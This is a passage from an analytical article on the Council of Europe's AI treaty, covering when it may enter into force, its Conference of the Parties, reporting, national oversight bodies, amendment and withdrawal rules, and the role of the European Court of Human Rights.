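Council of Europe treaties on technology normally take years to come into force. The data protection convention (Convention 108) opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and took effect on 1 October 1985, more than four and a half years later. The Convention on Cybercrime, which had the same entry-into-force rule as the AI treaty, opened for signature on 23 November 2001 and took effect on 1 July 2004, about two years and seven months later.

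To take effect as quickly as the cybercrime treaty did, the AI treaty would need to be in force by mid-April 2027. That would require all four missing ratifications by the end of December 2026. It has until about May 2029 to match the pace of Convention 108.

The wait did no lasting damage to either of the older treaties. Rotenberg counted 76 parties to the cybercrime treaty by early 2025, and 55 ratifications of Convention 108, including nine from outside the Council of Europe. The United States ratified the cybercrime treaty in 2006, two years after it took effect.

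Unlike with the earlier treaties, however, individual EU countries cannot help to bring the AI treaty into force, because the EU has exclusive competence. Four of the first five countries to ratify Convention 108 are now EU members (Sweden, France, Spain and Germany), as are four of the first five to ratify the cybercrime treaty (Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania).

The delay also prevents many countries from joining. The eleven states outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations may sign now, though six of them, including Australia and Mexico, have not yet signed. Other non-member countries, such as Brazil, India and South Korea, must wait until the treaty is in force. The Committee of Ministers can then invite them to join, but only if every existing party agrees. The European Parliament's co-rapporteurs hoped the treaty would become an international baseline,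 but most countries cannot join until four more signatories ratify it.

### The Conference of the Parties

After the treaty takes effect, its main supervisory body will be the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined and of the EU. Article 23 gives it six tasks:

- help the parties apply the treaty, and identify problems, including any that their declarations and reservations cause
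- consider additions and amendments
- make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty
- help the parties exchange information on legal, policy and technological developments
- help to settle disputes amicably
- cooperate with interested groups, including through public hearings where appropriate

The third task may be the most useful, because many of the treaty's terms are vague. For example, the Conference could recommend treating a decision as "substantially informed" by an AI system whenever an official saw the system's rating before making it. The recommendation would not bind the parties, but a government that ignored it would have to explain why, and national courts might take note of it.

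The Conference has no explicit power to declare that a party has broken the treaty or to impose a penalty. Its members are the governments whose conduct it examines. By contrast, under the Council of Europe's 2011 convention on violence against women, a group of independent experts visits countries and publishes its findings. The AI treaty has no such group, and its Conference may only propose to the Committee of Ministers "appropriate ways to engage relevant expertise".

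The treaty requires the parties to consult "periodically" but does not fix how often the Conference must meet. The Secretary General must convene a meeting whenever necessary, and whenever a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for one. Parties outside the Council of Europe, including the EU, help pay for the Conference, and each agrees its contribution with the Committee of Ministers.

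The EU's request for 27 votes is likely to be the hardest point to agree on in the rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within twelve months. A long dispute over votes could delay other work, because the Conference also needs the rules in place before it can decide the format of the parties' reports.

The Conference can restrict the participation of a party that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. So far the organisation has expelled only Russia, in 2022, and Russia has not signed the AI treaty. The Conference can take similar measures against a party that was never a member if the Committee of Ministers has broken off relations with it on comparable grounds.

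### Reports and national oversight bodies

Within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, each party must report to the Conference on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address the risks from private actors. Article 24 does not require the Conference to publish or grade the reports, so their value will depend on the rules of procedure and on whether other governments ask difficult questions.

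If the treaty took effect on 1 July 2027, the EU's first report would be due by 1 July 2029. By then, the AI Act's rules for most listed high-risk systems would have applied for about 19 months, but many older systems in public offices would not have to comply until August 2030. The report would give other parties an obvious occasion to ask how the EU protects the people those systems affect.

National bodies will handle day-to-day supervision. Under Article 26, each party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance. These bodies must be independent and impartial and have the necessary "powers, expertise and resources". Where practicable, a party with more than one body must help them cooperate with each other, and a party whose bodies are separate from its existing human rights institutions must help the two cooperate.

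Independent oversight is one of the treaty's firmer duties. A government would find it hard to call an oversight office independent if it sat inside the ministry that buys the government's AI systems. But oversight bodies check compliance with the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", which suggests that they will mainly apply national law. Even an excellent body may have little to enforce if that law is weak.

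The EU would probably rely on market surveillance and data protection authorities in its member states, and on the European Data Protection Supervisor for its own institutions. The UK has a harder task. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the work, which leaves some people without redress. Article 26 would let the UK keep several regulators but would oblige the government to show that together they could oversee everything the treaty covers.

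### Disputes, amendments and withdrawal

If two parties disagree about the treaty, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means "of their choice", which may include the Conference. Neither can force the other into court or arbitration. For example, if Norway joined and believed that the EU was failing to ensure proper records of AI systems in welfare offices, it could raise the matter in the Conference and ask the EU to accept an arbitrator, but the EU could decline.

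Such disputes will probably be rare anyway, because the people a government fails to protect are mostly its own residents, and other governments seldom make a diplomatic effort on their behalf.

Amending the treaty will be difficult because every party must accept a change, so each country that joins adds another possible veto. Any party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers may propose an amendment. The Conference gives its opinion on proposals from the other two, and the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the amendment. An approved amendment takes effect on the thirtieth day after the last party accepts it. Governments that wanted stricter rules, for instance on human oversight, would find it easier to negotiate a protocol, a separate agreement that binds only the countries that ratify it.

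Leaving is much simpler. A party may withdraw at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the Secretary General. This takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. A government facing serious criticism in the Conference could therefore leave the treaty within about four months, which limits how hard the other parties can push.

### What courts could still do

Article 14 gives a person who believes that a government has broken the treaty only the possibility of complaining to authorities in their own country. They cannot complain to the Conference, and the treaty does not create an international court to hear such complaints.

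EU law provides a stronger means of enforcement within the EU. The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for failing to carry out an agreement that binds the EU, but it decides whether to bring such a case, and a claimant cannot force it to.

People can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights once they have tried the remedies available in the country concerned. The Court hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including all 27 EU countries. It decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could not find a breach of the AI treaty itself. But if a benefits office used an AI system to refuse a claim and would not explain the result, the claimant could argue that her country had violated her right to a fair hearing or to respect for her private life. A judgment in her favour would bind the state,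 and the Committee of Ministers would monitor whether it complied.

As Stoyanova expects, the Court could use the AI treaty to interpret those rights, and it might not have to wait for four more ratifications. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, the Court held that it may take account of international agreements that the state concerned has not ratified. On that reasoning, it could refer to the AI treaty in a case against France, which will not be a party, or against the United Kingdom, which has only signed. The Court would probably give the treaty more weight if more European governments had accepted it.

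Cases at the European Court of Human Rights often take years, and the claimant must show that a human right was at stake, which may not be true of an ordinary error in a benefit calculation. The Court also has no jurisdiction over EU institutions, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. If an EU agency used an AI system unlawfully, the person affected would have to go to the EU's courts.
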